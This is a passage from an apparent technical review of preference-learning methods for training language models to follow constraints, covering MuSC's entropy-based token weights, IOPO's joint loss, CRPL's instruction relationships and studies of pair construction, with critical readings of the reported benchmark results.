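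The 30% figure is a guess, and the rate would vary widely between constraints. A model writing to an unhappy hotel guest will probably be formal even without being told to, so dropping the formal-tone constraint produces two formal letters. The model would almost never add the hotel's telephone number unprompted, so dropping that constraint reliably produces a response that violates it. If the model can't satisfy a constraint even when the prompt includes it, such as an exact word count, both responses fail and the pair doesn't teach the model to follow that constraint.

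Neither response has an obvious advantage on the constraints that remain in both instructions, so errors in the label should roughly cancel over many pairs. They may not cancel completely, because models do worse as the number of constraints grows. The rejected response, which answers the shorter list, could therefore satisfy the remaining constraints slightly more often, and DPO would then weakly train the model against satisfying them.

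Later work makes the same assumption explicit. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) adds constraints to an instruction one at a time. After each addition, it labels the new response as satisfying the added constraint and the previous response as breaking it. It trains a reward model for soft constraints on these labels and reports that they agree well with human judgments. *Instructions are all you need* (2026) also derives training labels for a reward model from the instructions themselves. This work gives some support to MuSC's premise, although a classifier that sees one response and one constraint at a time avoids the problem of the remaining constraints.

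Two papers from 2026 keep the idea and add checks. *CARL* (2026), which trains models to make plans, accepts only valid plans as chosen responses and uses responses to the same problem without its constraints as rejected ones. *VCIFBench* (2026), which covers questions about videos, uses GPT-5.2 to write the chosen responses and then checks and corrects them. Half of its rejected responses come from a weaker model that never saw the constraints. For the other half, the same model was told to change the chosen response so that it broke one specific constraint. Sometimes the model made only superficial changes, and people revised the result by hand. Since a model can fail to break a constraint even when told to, leaving the constraint out doesn't guarantee a violation either.

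MuSC's pairs have a clear advantage over edits by a stronger model because both responses are self-sampled, so no outside style appears only in the chosen responses, as DeepSeek-R1's style did in the IF-CRITIC experiment. The two responses are still separate samples, with the irrelevant differences that SPaR tries to remove. Huang and colleagues argue that similar instructions keep the responses at a reasonable edit distance, but they don't report the distances.

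### Weighting tokens by a change in uncertainty

Even when the label is right about the dropped constraint, ordinary DPO promotes the whole chosen poem, "Moonlight" included. The second component of MuSC addresses this inside the loss. Token-weighted versions of DPO multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight of its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t r_t^w \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \beta \sum_t r_t^l \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}\Big)$$

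If every weight is 1, this is DPO. The difficulty is finding good weights. BMC gives more weight to tokens on which the two responses differ, and TI-DPO, the method in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), calculates weights from gradients. Huang and colleagues use the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy:

$$H_t(x) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

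The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next and high when many tokens are about equally likely. With $x$ as the full instruction and $x_{\text{drop}}$ as the shortened one, the weights are

$$r_t^w = \min\!\left(\frac{H_t(x)}{H_t(x_{\text{drop}})},\, 2\right), \qquad r_t^l = \min\!\left(\frac{H_t(x_{\text{drop}})}{H_t(x)},\, 2\right)$$

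Huang and colleagues call this calibrated entropy. Dividing one entropy by the other is meant to remove uncertainty unrelated to the dropped constraints, such as uncertainty about which of two phrases is more fluent. The cap of 2 keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating training.

Suppose the dropped constraint is the hotel manager's ban on exclamation marks, and the rejected letter contains "We are so sorry!" Only a full stop and an exclamation mark are plausible at that point. Given the full instruction, the model assigns them probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, so the entropy is 0.42. Given the shortened instruction, it assigns 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67. The weight is the entropy under the shortened instruction divided by the entropy under the full one, or 1.59, so the loss penalizes the exclamation mark about 1.6 times as strongly as DPO would. If the probabilities under the full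 instruction were 0.95 and 0.05, the ratio would be 3.4 and the cap would reduce it to 2. A full stop at the same point in a chosen letter would get the inverse weight, 0.63, because the model already tends to produce it there and needs less training to do so.

The example works because the model is confident about a different token from the one in the rejected letter. But entropy at a position is the same whichever token fills it, so if the rejected letter had a correct full stop there, the loss would also push that down 1.6 times as hard. Huang and colleagues instead explain the weights by treating low entropy as a sign that the token itself fits the instruction. If so, the formula seems to weight rejected tokens the wrong way, since one that fits the full instruction would get the heaviest penalty.

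Shared openings cause another problem. If both letters begin "Dear Ms Ortega", the gradients for those words cancel in ordinary DPO. With MuSC's weights, a shared token could have a weight of 0.63 in the chosen response and 1.59 in the rejected one, and would lose probability although the label contains no information about it. The derivation in the paper doesn't cover this case. It treats the weights as letting $\beta$ vary from token to token, and a normalising term for the starting point cancels between the two responses, much as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. This cancellation requires the same $\beta$ at the same point in both responses, but MuSC gives the two sides different weights, so support for the weights has to come from experiments.

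### From one overall judgment to MuSC

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct in two settings. One used 2,000 instructions from the WizardLM dataset. In the other, each model generated its own instructions after seeing ten examples from InFoBench. The method needs no judge for training, but GPT-4o judged all the main benchmarks. The evaluation includes no test like IFEval, which checks constraints with code.

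The baselines differ in how they judge responses. In Self-Reward, the self-judging method from SPaR's tests, the model judges each response as a whole. A second version uses Branch-Solve-Merge (BSM), which divides the evaluation into separate questions and combines the answers. Another uses GPT-4 as the judge. The table below shows the results for self-generated instructions; the FollowBench column gives instruction accuracy in percent.

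| Training | Llama: CFBench instruction accuracy | Llama: FollowBench | Llama: ComplexBench | Qwen: CFBench instruction accuracy | Qwen: FollowBench | Qwen: ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.24 | 62.39 | 61.49 | 0.36 | 59.81 | 67.24 |
| Self-Reward | 0.26 | 61.20 | 62.45 | 0.38 | 55.36 | 66.98 |
| Self-Reward, GPT-4 as judge | 0.25 | 62.18 | 64.05 | – | – | – |
| Self-Reward with BSM | 0.28 | 64.30 | 64.13 | 0.38 | 57.83 | 67.02 |
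| MuSC | 0.32 | 66.71 | 65.98 | 0.42 | 62.60 | 69.39 |

BSM differs from Self-Reward only in its scoring. For Llama, switching to BSM raised CFBench instruction accuracy from 0.26 to 0.28 and also improved results on the other two benchmarks. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4 helped less on all three, though only slightly less on ComplexBench. The gain from BSM agrees with the checklist experiment, in which dividing up the judgment also helped. For Qwen, however, BSM made no difference on CFBench, and both versions of Self-Reward left the model worse on FollowBench than before training. Llama's two-point gain on CFBench could also easily be chance.

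Switching from BSM to MuSC adds four points on CFBench for both models, but it changes how the pairs are built, adds the token weights and removes judging, all at once.

MuSC's lead over BSM was larger on some benchmarks for Llama models that had never had preference training. A version fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset scored 33.64 on FollowBench before training, 39.24 with BSM and 48.93 with MuSC. Its instruction accuracy on CFBench rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with BSM and to 0.25 with MuSC. Across Qwen2.5 models, the gain in instruction accuracy from MuSC training shrank with model size, from 11 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 5 points at 32 billion.

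### What the pairs add and what the weights add

An ablation removes the token weights and keeps the pairs. Huang and colleagues ran it with DPO and with two related losses, SimPO, which needs no reference model, and IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. These are the scores for Llama:

| Instructions | Loss | CFBench instruction accuracy, no weights | CFBench instruction accuracy, weights | AlpacaEval length-controlled, no weights | AlpacaEval length-controlled, weights |
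|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-generated | DPO | 0.28 | 0.32 | 21.49 | 23.87 |
| self-generated | SimPO | 0.30 | 0.31 | 19.59 | 22.92 |
| self-generated | IPO | 0.33 | 0.37 | 20.42 | 23.18 |
| existing | DPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 20.96 | 23.74 |
| existing | SimPO | 0.31 | 0.31 | 22.02 | 23.28 |
| existing | IPO | 0.30 | 0.32 | 22.04 | 24.56 |

The untrained model scored 0.24 on CFBench and 21.07 on AlpacaEval. Averaged over the six comparisons, training on the pairs alone raised instruction accuracy by about six points, and adding the weights raised it by about two more. So roughly three quarters of the gain in following constraints came from the pairs. On AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation, training on the pairs alone produced no average gain, and the weights produced the whole 2.5-point improvement.

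The six-point gain is over an untrained model, so it isn't evidence that constraint-level pairs beat response-level ones. The relevant comparison is with BSM, and the constraint-level pairs alone have almost no lead over it. With DPO on self-generated instructions, both scored 0.28. On existing instructions, the pairs alone scored 0.30 and BSM scored 0.29. These results suggest that dropping constraints, which requires no judging, produces pairs about as good as those from a judge that divides up its evaluation. If so, MuSC's advantage over BSM on self-generated instructions comes entirely from the weights.

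The evidence for that attribution is weak because the tables are inconsistent. All five scores for DPO without weights on self-generated instructions also appear elsewhere in the paper as the scores for weighting by entropy without calibration, so at least one label must be wrong. MuSC's instruction accuracy for Llama on existing instructions is 0.30 in the main results and 0.34 in a comparison of uncertainty measures, although the AlpacaEval scores and response lengths match exactly. It looks like the same model was judged twice, and the four-point difference is as large as the biggest effect of the weights in the ablation. Huang and colleagues also describe the differences between DPO, SimPO and IPO, including one of five points, as not statistically significant.

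The evidence that the weights protect other abilities is more consistent. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, untrained Llama scored 59.15. After training on self-generated instructions, it scored 62.20 with the weights and 56.71 without them. The difference is only nine problems, but the weights also helped in the other three HumanEval comparisons, by 1.8 to 4.3 points, and in all six AlpacaEval comparisons. HumanEval is scored by running the code against tests, so GPT-4o's preferences can't explain its results. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, hardly changed.

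Huang and colleagues infer that the weights focus training on constraints without affecting other abilities. They also found that the loss fell faster with the weights than without them, and faster with MuSC than with Self-Reward, which they take as a sign of cleaner contrasts. But a faster drop shows only that the model can tell the responses apart more easily, possibly by using an irrelevant feature.

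### Dropping, negating or substituting

The rejected response could also come from an instruction in which some constraints are altered instead of missing. An appendix to the paper compares dropping with two such schemes. In one, the model replaces a constraint with its opposite, and in the other with an unrelated constraint. (RPO also reverses constraints, but to make the chosen response perfect.)

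| Change to the instruction | Llama: CFBench instruction accuracy | Llama: AlpacaEval | Qwen: CFBench instruction accuracy | Qwen: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.24 | 21.07 | 0.36 | 15.53 |
| drop | 0.34 | 23.43 | 0.43 | 19.31 |
| negate | 0.28 | 18.94 | 0.37 | 17.82 |
| substitute | 0.28 | 20.48 | 0.39 | 19.05 |

Negating constraints did worse than dropping them, even though negation should make a violation more certain. After inspecting the data, Huang and colleagues concluded that altered constraints take the rejected response too far from the original instruction. This is plausible, because a model told to use exclamation marks may scatter them through the letter, a mistake it would rarely make by itself. A model that never saw the ban on them makes the sort of slip that comes from overlooking a constraint, so training on pairs made by dropping constraints is closer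 to what the model needs.

The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The main result for Llama is 0.30, but this table gives 0.34. With the lower figure, dropping would lead the other schemes by two points instead of six. The Qwen scores for dropping are identical in all five columns to those of a run that the paper elsewhere describes as using perplexity instead of entropy for the token weights, so the token weighting may differ between the schemes compared. The captions on the negation and substitution prompts also appear to be swapped, so the table's rows for those two schemes may be swapped too.

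The share of constraints dropped also matters. As it rose from 10% to 50%, CFBench scores first improved and then declined a little, while AlpacaEval scores fell considerably at the higher shares. Huang and colleagues chose 30% after seeing these results, and they report MuSC's main gains on the same two benchmarks, so those gains may be slightly overstated.

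## Changing one constraint in the instruction

MuSC uses its shortened instruction to produce a rejected response and then throws the instruction away. Input-output preference optimisation (IOPO) keeps both instructions in the training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, argue that a model struggles to notice fine-grained constraints if training only ever compares two responses to one instruction, and that training should also compare two instructions for one response. (This is a different group from those behind CFBench and HiR.)

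### Two instructions and two responses

The method starts from an instruction $x_1$ and a response $y_1$ that satisfies it. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models being trained, edits the constraints to produce a new instruction $x_2$ that $y_1$ does not satisfy. It then writes a response $y_2$ to $x_2$ and scores it, and Zhang and colleagues keep only responses with full marks. Each response should therefore fully satisfy its own instruction.

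Suppose $x_1$ asks for a letter that ends with the hotel's telephone number, and $x_2$ is identical except that the letter must end with the manager's email address. The two instructions and two letters give four combinations:

| | $y_1$: ends with the telephone number | $y_2$: ends with the email address |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$: asks for the telephone number | match | mismatch |
| $x_2$: asks for the email address | mismatch | match |

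IOPO trains the model to prefer the two matches, as a group, to the two mismatches. Let $r_{ij} = \hat r_\theta(x_i, y_j)$ be the implicit reward of response $j$ under instruction $i$. Zhang and colleagues add up the rewards in each group and apply the Bradley–Terry model to the totals, so the probability that the matches win is $\sigma(r_{11} + r_{22} - r_{12} - r_{21})$. They then write the loss as four comparisons:

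$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{11}-r_{12}) + (r_{11}-r_{21}) + (r_{22}-r_{21}) + (r_{22}-r_{12})\big]\Big)$$

They call $r_{11}-r_{12}$ and $r_{22}-r_{21}$ output preferences, because the instruction stays the same and the response changes. They call $r_{11}-r_{21}$ and $r_{22}-r_{12}$ input preferences, because the response stays the same and the instruction changes.

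### What the input comparisons add

Each matching reward appears twice in the square brackets with a plus sign, and each mismatched reward appears twice with a minus sign. The factor of one half removes the duplication:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2r_{11} + 2r_{22} - 2r_{12} - 2r_{21}\big] = \underbrace{(r_{11}-r_{12})}_{m_1} + \underbrace{(r_{22}-r_{21})}_{m_2}$$

Here $m_1$ is the ordinary DPO margin for a pair under $x_1$ with $y_1$ chosen, and $m_2$ is the margin for a pair under $x_2$ with $y_2$ chosen. The IOPO loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(m_1+m_2)$. The same four rewards can be grouped as $(r_{11}-r_{21}) + (r_{22}-r_{12})$, so the input comparisons always have the same sum as the output comparisons. Deleting the input comparisons and the factor of one half would leave the loss unchanged.

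Ordinary DPO on the same two pairs minimises $-\log\sigma(m_1) - \log\sigma(m_2)$. IOPO differs only in putting both margins into one sigmoid. The two losses have the same gradient at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, but their gradients differ later. Suppose $m_1 = 3$ and $m_2 = -1$, so the model still prefers the letter with the telephone number when the instruction asks for the email address. DPO gives the pair the model has learned a gradient multiplier of 0.05 and the pair it ranks wrongly a multiplier of 0.73. IOPO gives both pairs 0.12, because the margins sum to 2, and so does much less to correct the mistake.

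The sum can be written as $(r_{11}-r_{12}) - (r_{21}-r_{22})$, so IOPO requires the model to favor $y_1$ over $y_2$ more strongly under $x_1$ than under $x_2$. The model doesn't have to rank the letters correctly under both instructions.

The claim about input preferences is still partly true. If the model's preference between the letters doesn't depend on the changed constraint, then $m_2 = -m_1$ and the loss can't fall below its starting value, so IOPO does force the model to take the change into account. But DPO on both pairs does too, for the same reason. The model learns about the constraint from seeing the same two responses with opposite labels, which also happens in RPO when it keeps both of its pairs.

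Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning* (MAPL), train on a separate preference between prompts for the same response. MAPL takes responses from existing preference data and uses code to write constraints that a response is known to satisfy or break. For a letter of 140 words, one prompt might require at least 100 words and the other at least 200. The loss for a single response $y$ is $-\log\sigma(r(x_w,y) - r(x_l,y))$, where $x_w$ is the prompt that $y$ fits better and $x_l$ is the other prompt.

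In DPO, the normalising sum $Z(x)$ cancels only because both responses answer the same instruction. When the comparison is between two instructions and DPO's implicit reward replaces a separate reward model, the difference $\beta\log Z(x_w) - \beta\log Z(x_l)$ remains, so the comparison doesn't reduce to DPO margins. In IOPO, each instruction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $Z$ cancels.

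Another MAPL objective compares how strongly one response should be preferred over the other under two prompts. The loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the difference between two DPO margins, the same form as the IOPO loss. Sun and colleagues use it when an added constraint should strengthen or weaken a preference without necessarily reversing it.

### Edits that leave a tie

That weaker requirement may suit IOPO's data. The 72B model creates $x_2$ by adding, deleting or revising constraints, and the procedure picks one of these operations at random with equal probability.

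Both labels can be true only if the edit revises a constraint. If the edit only adds one, such as requiring a sentence of apology, the new letter $y_2$ satisfies the longer list and therefore everything in $x_1$. Both letters then satisfy every constraint in $x_1$, and nothing in those constraints makes $y_1$ better. If the edit only deletes a constraint, $y_1$ still satisfies every constraint in $x_2$, whatever the prompt asks of the editor.

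Separate DPO pairs would train the model to prefer one of two equally good responses in these cases. The joint loss doesn't require that preference, since margins of 0 and 4 satisfy it as well as margins of 2 and 2. The 72B model's final plausibility check on each set of four combinations may remove many of these ties. If many remain, the joint loss has an advantage over DPO on the same pairs, though it comes from tolerating doubtful labels. Comparing the two losses on revised constraints alone would test this, because the advantage should then disappear.

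### TRACE and the gains over DPO

Zhang and colleagues built their training data, called TRACE, by having Qwen2-72B-Instruct expand simple instructions into complex ones. The training set has 119,345 instructions, with an average of 4.36 constraints each and a maximum of 15. They also made a test set of 1,042 instructions, which annotators corrected by hand. GPT-4o scores each constraint from 0 to 10, and they use a strict form of instruction accuracy that counts a response as correct only if every constraint gets a 10.

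The IOPO paper reports eight scores for each of the two models it trained, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. IOPO beat DPO by an average of 2.18 points on TRACE and 2.83 points on IFEval, CFBench and ComplexBench. (The paper's conclusion gives 3.13 for those three benchmarks, but its results table supports 2.83.) IOPO led by 7.2 points with Qwen and 6.7 with Llama on IFEval's strict instruction accuracy, but never by more than 2 points on CFBench. On the 200 TRACE instructions with a single constraint, its leads of 3.0 and 2.5 points amount to six and five instructions.

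DPO and IOPO differed in both training data and computation in this comparison. DPO's chosen response was the original one from TRACE, and the 72B model wrote the rejected response to be deliberately worse at following the constraints, so DPO's training data did not include $x_2$ or $y_2$. IOPO processes four combinations at a time, so it used twice as much memory as DPO and took 34.3 hours to train instead of 26.3.

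Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer control by training DPO on both of IOPO's pairs, with the same number of tokens. They plot the results without giving exact numbers, but their ablation without input preferences has the same formula and uses the same pairs, so its scores can stand in for the control's. The table shows accuracy on TRACE instructions with several constraints, strict instruction accuracy on IFEval, instruction accuracy on CFBench, and the mean of all eight scores.

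| Training | Qwen: TRACE | Qwen: IFEval | Qwen: CFBench | Qwen: mean | Llama: TRACE | Llama: IFEval | Llama: CFBench | Llama: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 54.5 | 51.6 | 39.1 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 74.3 | 35.7 | 61.3 |
| DPO, deliberately worse answers | 67.2 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 48.1 | 69.5 |
| DPO, IOPO's two pairs | 67.1 | 56.7 | 46.8 | 65.2 | 69.0 | 77.9 | 48.3 | 70.6 |
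| input comparisons only | 66.7 | 55.1 | 46.6 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 77.3 | 48.6 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 47.0 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 78.2 | 49.9 | 72.0 |

Nearly half of IOPO's lead over DPO comes from the data. Training DPO on IOPO's pairs raised the mean score by 1.3 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, and the joint loss added another 1.5 and 1.4. The new pairs account for 6.4 points of the largest gain, Llama's 6.7-point lead on IFEval. DPO with deliberately worse answers had lowered Llama's score on that benchmark below its untrained level, and switching to the new pairs recovered the loss.

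The rejected responses probably explain much of this. A response that a model wrote to be bad may have flaws that real responses rarely have. Jiang and colleagues suggested this about BMC, where GPT-4 made good responses worse. In IOPO, the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different instruction. The same 72B model writes both the chosen and rejected responses, so they can't be told apart by author.

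The joint loss beat DPO trained on the same pairs in all 16 scores, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain, although the scores come from only two pairs of trained models and aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this remaining gain to modelling input preferences. That explanation can't be right in its simple form, because the joint loss contains only the two DPO margins. The gain could come from the tolerance for ties described above, or from larger batches. If each GPU handles one item at a time in both runs, as their settings suggest, an IOPO update averages over twice as many pairs as a DPO update.

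Input comparisons can still be useful by themselves. The ablation that removes the output preferences compares each response under the two instructions and ignores the leftover $Z$ terms. It did about as well as DPO on the same pairs, slightly worse for Qwen and slightly better for Llama. Another variant of IOPO keeps only half of the terms and trains on $2r_{11} - r_{12} - r_{21}$. In this version, the input comparison is no longer redundant. The variant needs about 1.5 times as much memory as DPO, while full IOPO needs twice as much. Its average gain over DPO was 2.03 points, compared with 2.51 for full IOPO.

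### The objection from Reverse Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues, who developed RPO, criticise IOPO because it needs two perfect responses and because its chosen and rejected responses always differ by only one constraint. RPO can pair any two differing responses, while IOPO has to generate a new response for each edited instruction and discard it if it isn't perfect. IOPO therefore depends on a strong model, and its training text isn't self-sampled.

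The point about the difference is less convincing. The editing prompt asks the 72B model to change "items" in the list, so an edit can affect several constraints. Pairs with a constraint gap of one did worst in the RPO experiments, but those responses were sampled independently and labeled by an imperfect judge, so the finding may not carry over to responses that a model wrote for two deliberately different instructions. Huang and colleagues didn't include IOPO in their benchmarks, so they offer no direct evidence that RPO works better.

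### Four relationships between instructions

IOPO doesn't control whether the responses that satisfy $x_1$ can also satisfy $x_2$, which is why adding and deleting constraints can produce ties. Li and colleagues base Cross-Relational Preference Learning (CRPL) on this relationship. They compare the sets of all responses that satisfy an instruction before and after one constraint changes. The new set can lie inside the old one, contain it, partly overlap with it, or share nothing with it. They call the first two cases containment and the last disjointness.

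With an original limit of under 150 words, letters of various lengths fall into these regions:

| Relationship | New limit | Satisfies both | Only the original | Only the new one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| containment, stricter | under 100 words | 90 words | 120 words | – | 180 words |
| containment, looser | under 200 words | 120 words | – | 170 words | 220 words |
| partial overlap | 100 to 200 words | 120 words | 80 words | 170 words | 220 words |
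| disjoint | at least 200 words | – | 120 words | 220 words | 170 words |

DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model much larger than the models being trained, splits an instruction into its hard constraints and rewrites one at a time. Some constraints don't allow every relationship between the original and the rewrite. For example, a request to answer in English has no version that partly overlaps with it, and the prompt instructs the model to decline in such cases. The model can make that request stricter by adding another, such as using only lowercase letters. It also writes a short program for each constraint, and these programs determine which region a response belongs to.

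A preference pair combines a response that satisfies an instruction with one that doesn't, and the two come from different regions. With partial overlap, the letters of 80 and 120 words are acceptable under the original limit and those of 170 and 220 words are not, so four pairs are possible. Under the new limit, the letters of 120 and 170 words are acceptable and those of 80 and 220 words are not, which gives four more pairs.

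The 80-word letter beats the 170-word one under the original limit but loses to it under the new one, so the model has to read the limit to get both pairs right. The 120-word letter beats the 220-word one under either limit, so a general preference for shorter letters would be enough to get that pair right. The model learns about the upper boundary from comparing 120 words with 170 under the original limit, and about the lower boundary from comparing 120 with 80 under the new one. The 120-word and 170-word letters are equally acceptable under the new limit, so the method forms no pair from them, whereas an IOPO edit could have produced a label for that comparison.

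Li and colleagues tested whether this variety helps with partial overlap, using four kinds of pair from different regions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on all four reached an instruction accuracy of 81.3% on 108 held-out IFEval prompts. Leaving out one kind at a time lowered accuracy to between 77.1% and 79.2%, a difference of two to five prompts. These results support using several kinds of pair, but the differences are too small to show which kind helps most.

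The ablation by relationship, mentioned earlier for its results on incompatible constraints, started from a higher score of 90.7% with all four relationships:

| Relationship left out | Instruction accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.7 | – |
| containment, stricter | 85.9 | 4.8 |
| containment, looser | 84.7 | 6.0 |
| partial overlap | 84.3 | 6.4 |
| disjoint | 82.9 | 7.8 |

The four drops add up to 25 points, but the full method gained only 19.5 points over the untrained model, so the drops can't be separate contributions. The relationships may reinforce each other, or removing one may also have reduced the amount of training data.

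It is also unclear what the altered instructions looked like. In the paper's appendix, the prompts for looser and disjoint constraints repeat the prompt for stricter ones word for word. This is probably a copying mistake, since a single prompt is unlikely to have produced four relationships. Untrained Qwen's accuracy was 71.2% on the original instructions but only 58.8% on the looser ones, which is odd because any response that satisfies the original constraint also satisfies a looser one. The altered set may contain harder prompts or clumsier wording, or some of its "looser" constraints may not be looser.

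For the relationships not covered earlier, these are the instruction accuracies after training:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Stricter | Looser | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 53.7 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| rejection sampling | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| From Complex to Simple | 62.5 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| AutoIF | 51.2 | 57.5 | 50.0 |
| CRPL | 68.8 | 67.5 | 62.5 |

CRPL scores highest in every column, as expected of a model trained on this kind of alteration. All the scores are close to multiples of 1.25, which suggests about 80 responses per column. If so, CRPL's 7.5-point leads over the next-best method on looser and partly overlapping constraints each amount to six responses.

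### The comparison on 12,000 pairs

For their main test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 12,000 pairs from each method. They averaged constraint and instruction accuracy over four test sets, which include IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench:

| Training | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|
| untrained | 52.8 |
| rejection sampling | 53.4 |
| AutoIF | 55.5 |
| CRPL, prompts from IFBench's training set | 60.9 |
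| CRPL, prompts from IFEval | 62.4 |

CRPL's lead of 6.9 points over AutoIF is large for this field. As the researchers added training data, CRPL kept improving while the other methods gained little, so the quantity of data doesn't seem to explain the lead.

However, the model that scored 62.4 was trained on IFEval prompts, and one of the four test sets consists of other prompts from IFEval. Without its IFEval scores of 90.7% and 94.3%, the model averages about 52.4 on the other three test sets, compared with 48.2 for AutoIF and 45.4 for the untrained model, assuming the main average uses those same figures. That reduces its lead over AutoIF from 6.9 to about 4.2 points. The two methods are level on IFBench, so the remaining lead comes entirely from the other two test sets. The calculation for AutoIF uses 74.1% as its instruction accuracy on IFEval, because 84.1% is probably a misprint.

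Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on either IFEval or IFBench prompts raised its instruction accuracy on IFEval from 85.0% to 88.2%, so it didn't need IFEval prompts to improve on IFEval. On IFBench, training on IFBench prompts raised accuracy from 33.2% to 41.6%, while training on IFEval prompts raised it only to 36.1%. The newer Qwen3-8B already scored 89.4% on IFEval and stayed within half a point of that after training on either set. The gain of almost 20 points on the 7-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't generalise to stronger models, which have less room to improve on IFEval.

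The comparison with rejection sampling is the most direct test of whether altering the instruction helps, because both methods use the same number of pairs and chosen responses from DeepSeek-V3.1. But the rejected responses in rejection sampling come from Qwen, so DPO can reward DeepSeek's style, as it may have done in the IF-CRITIC experiment. Li and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3.1 as the source of responses for CRPL. If that includes the rejected responses, part of CRPL's 9-point lead over rejection sampling could come from removing this difference in style. CRPL also checks each constraint with separate code, which may improve its labels.

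### Reruns of SPaR and UltraIF

Li and colleagues also tested online DPO, in which the current model generates new responses in every round. They reran SPaR this way, as well as UltraIF, which trains a model to compose complex instructions and then samples and evaluates responses to them. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both scored below the untrained model's average of 52.8, while CRPL improved on it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SPaR averaged 55.7 and UltraIF 57.3, compared with 58.1 and 59.3 for the two versions of CRPL.

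The failure on Qwen conflicts with the steady gains that Cheng and colleagues reported for SPaR on Llama, Mistral and GLM models. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of supervision from a more advanced model. If their rerun left out the GPT-4o-Mini examples used to prepare SPaR's smaller models, it tested a weaker version of the method. Li and colleagues used SPaR's released code but trained all the methods with low-rank adapters, which update a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Settings that worked well for CRPL may not have worked well for the other methods.

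Li and colleagues do not compare CRPL with the most similar methods, IOPO, MuSC and RPO, which also build training data from altered instructions. Their results are evidence that using altered instructions can work better than sampling more responses to the original ones, but they do not show whether controlling the relationship between the instructions works better than IOPO's looser edits or RPO's reversals.

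## Other properties of the pairs that could explain the gains

Most of the methods described so far change several properties of a preference pair at once. When SPaR repairs a letter to the hotel guest, the label reflects little besides the missing telephone number. But the chosen letter is also perfect, shares more text with the rejected one, and may satisfy two or three more constraints than it did before the repair. Each of these changes could improve the trained model by itself. Some researchers have varied such properties separately, mostly with ordinary sampled responses, and their results suggest how much gain to expect without finer labels.

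### 48,000 prompts and two sources of pairs

*A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write 48,000 prompts. Each prompt combines four, five or six of 23 hard constraints, such as a fixed number of parentheses or a one-sentence summary at the end. Code checks every constraint, so judging errors have almost no effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the responses and was also the model being trained.

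The researchers collected pairs in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model wrote 64 independent responses to each prompt, and code counted the constraints each response satisfied. The researchers then picked pairs with the counts they wanted, such as four for the chosen response and one for the rejected response.

Tree search builds responses in stretches of text. From a partial response $s$, the model proposes four continuations. The search completes each one several times and averages the scores to get a value $Q$. It then extends the continuation $a$ with the highest

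$$Q(s,a) + \Pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $\Pi$ reflects the probability the model assigns to the continuation, and $N$ counts visits, so the second term favors continuations that the search has rarely tried. Completing two continuations of the same partial response gives a pair of responses that share an opening and differ afterwards.

Kim and colleagues tested the trained models on IFEval, whose constraint types they had excluded from training, and on three harder sets of about 500 prompts that combine four, five or six IFEval constraints. The scores below are the percentage of responses that satisfy every constraint in the prompt, with 16 responses per prompt.

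### The difference in constraints met

The table shows results for rejection sampling on training prompts with four constraints.

| Chosen meets | Rejected meets | IFEval | Four-constraint test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | – | 71.71 | 27.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 79.24 | 37.49 |
| 4 | 2 | 77.44 | 37.69 |
| 4 | 3 | 74.09 | 33.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 79.04 | 39.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 78.66 | 38.47 |
| 3 | 2 | 74.60 | 33.59 |

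When the chosen response was perfect, narrowing the difference in counts from three to one removed about two thirds of the gain on IFEval. Making the chosen response imperfect barely reduced the gain as long as the difference stayed the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that the difference between the responses matters more than how correct either one is. Pairs with a difference of one produced the smallest gains, as did pairs with a constraint gap of one in the RPO experiment.

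The last row does not fit well with the argument from the A-to-F example. With counts of three and two, the rejected response may satisfy the constraint that the chosen one breaks, a conflict that cannot occur with counts of four and three. If failures were random, half of the three-and-two pairs would contain this conflict. Yet the model trained on them did slightly better on all four test sets.

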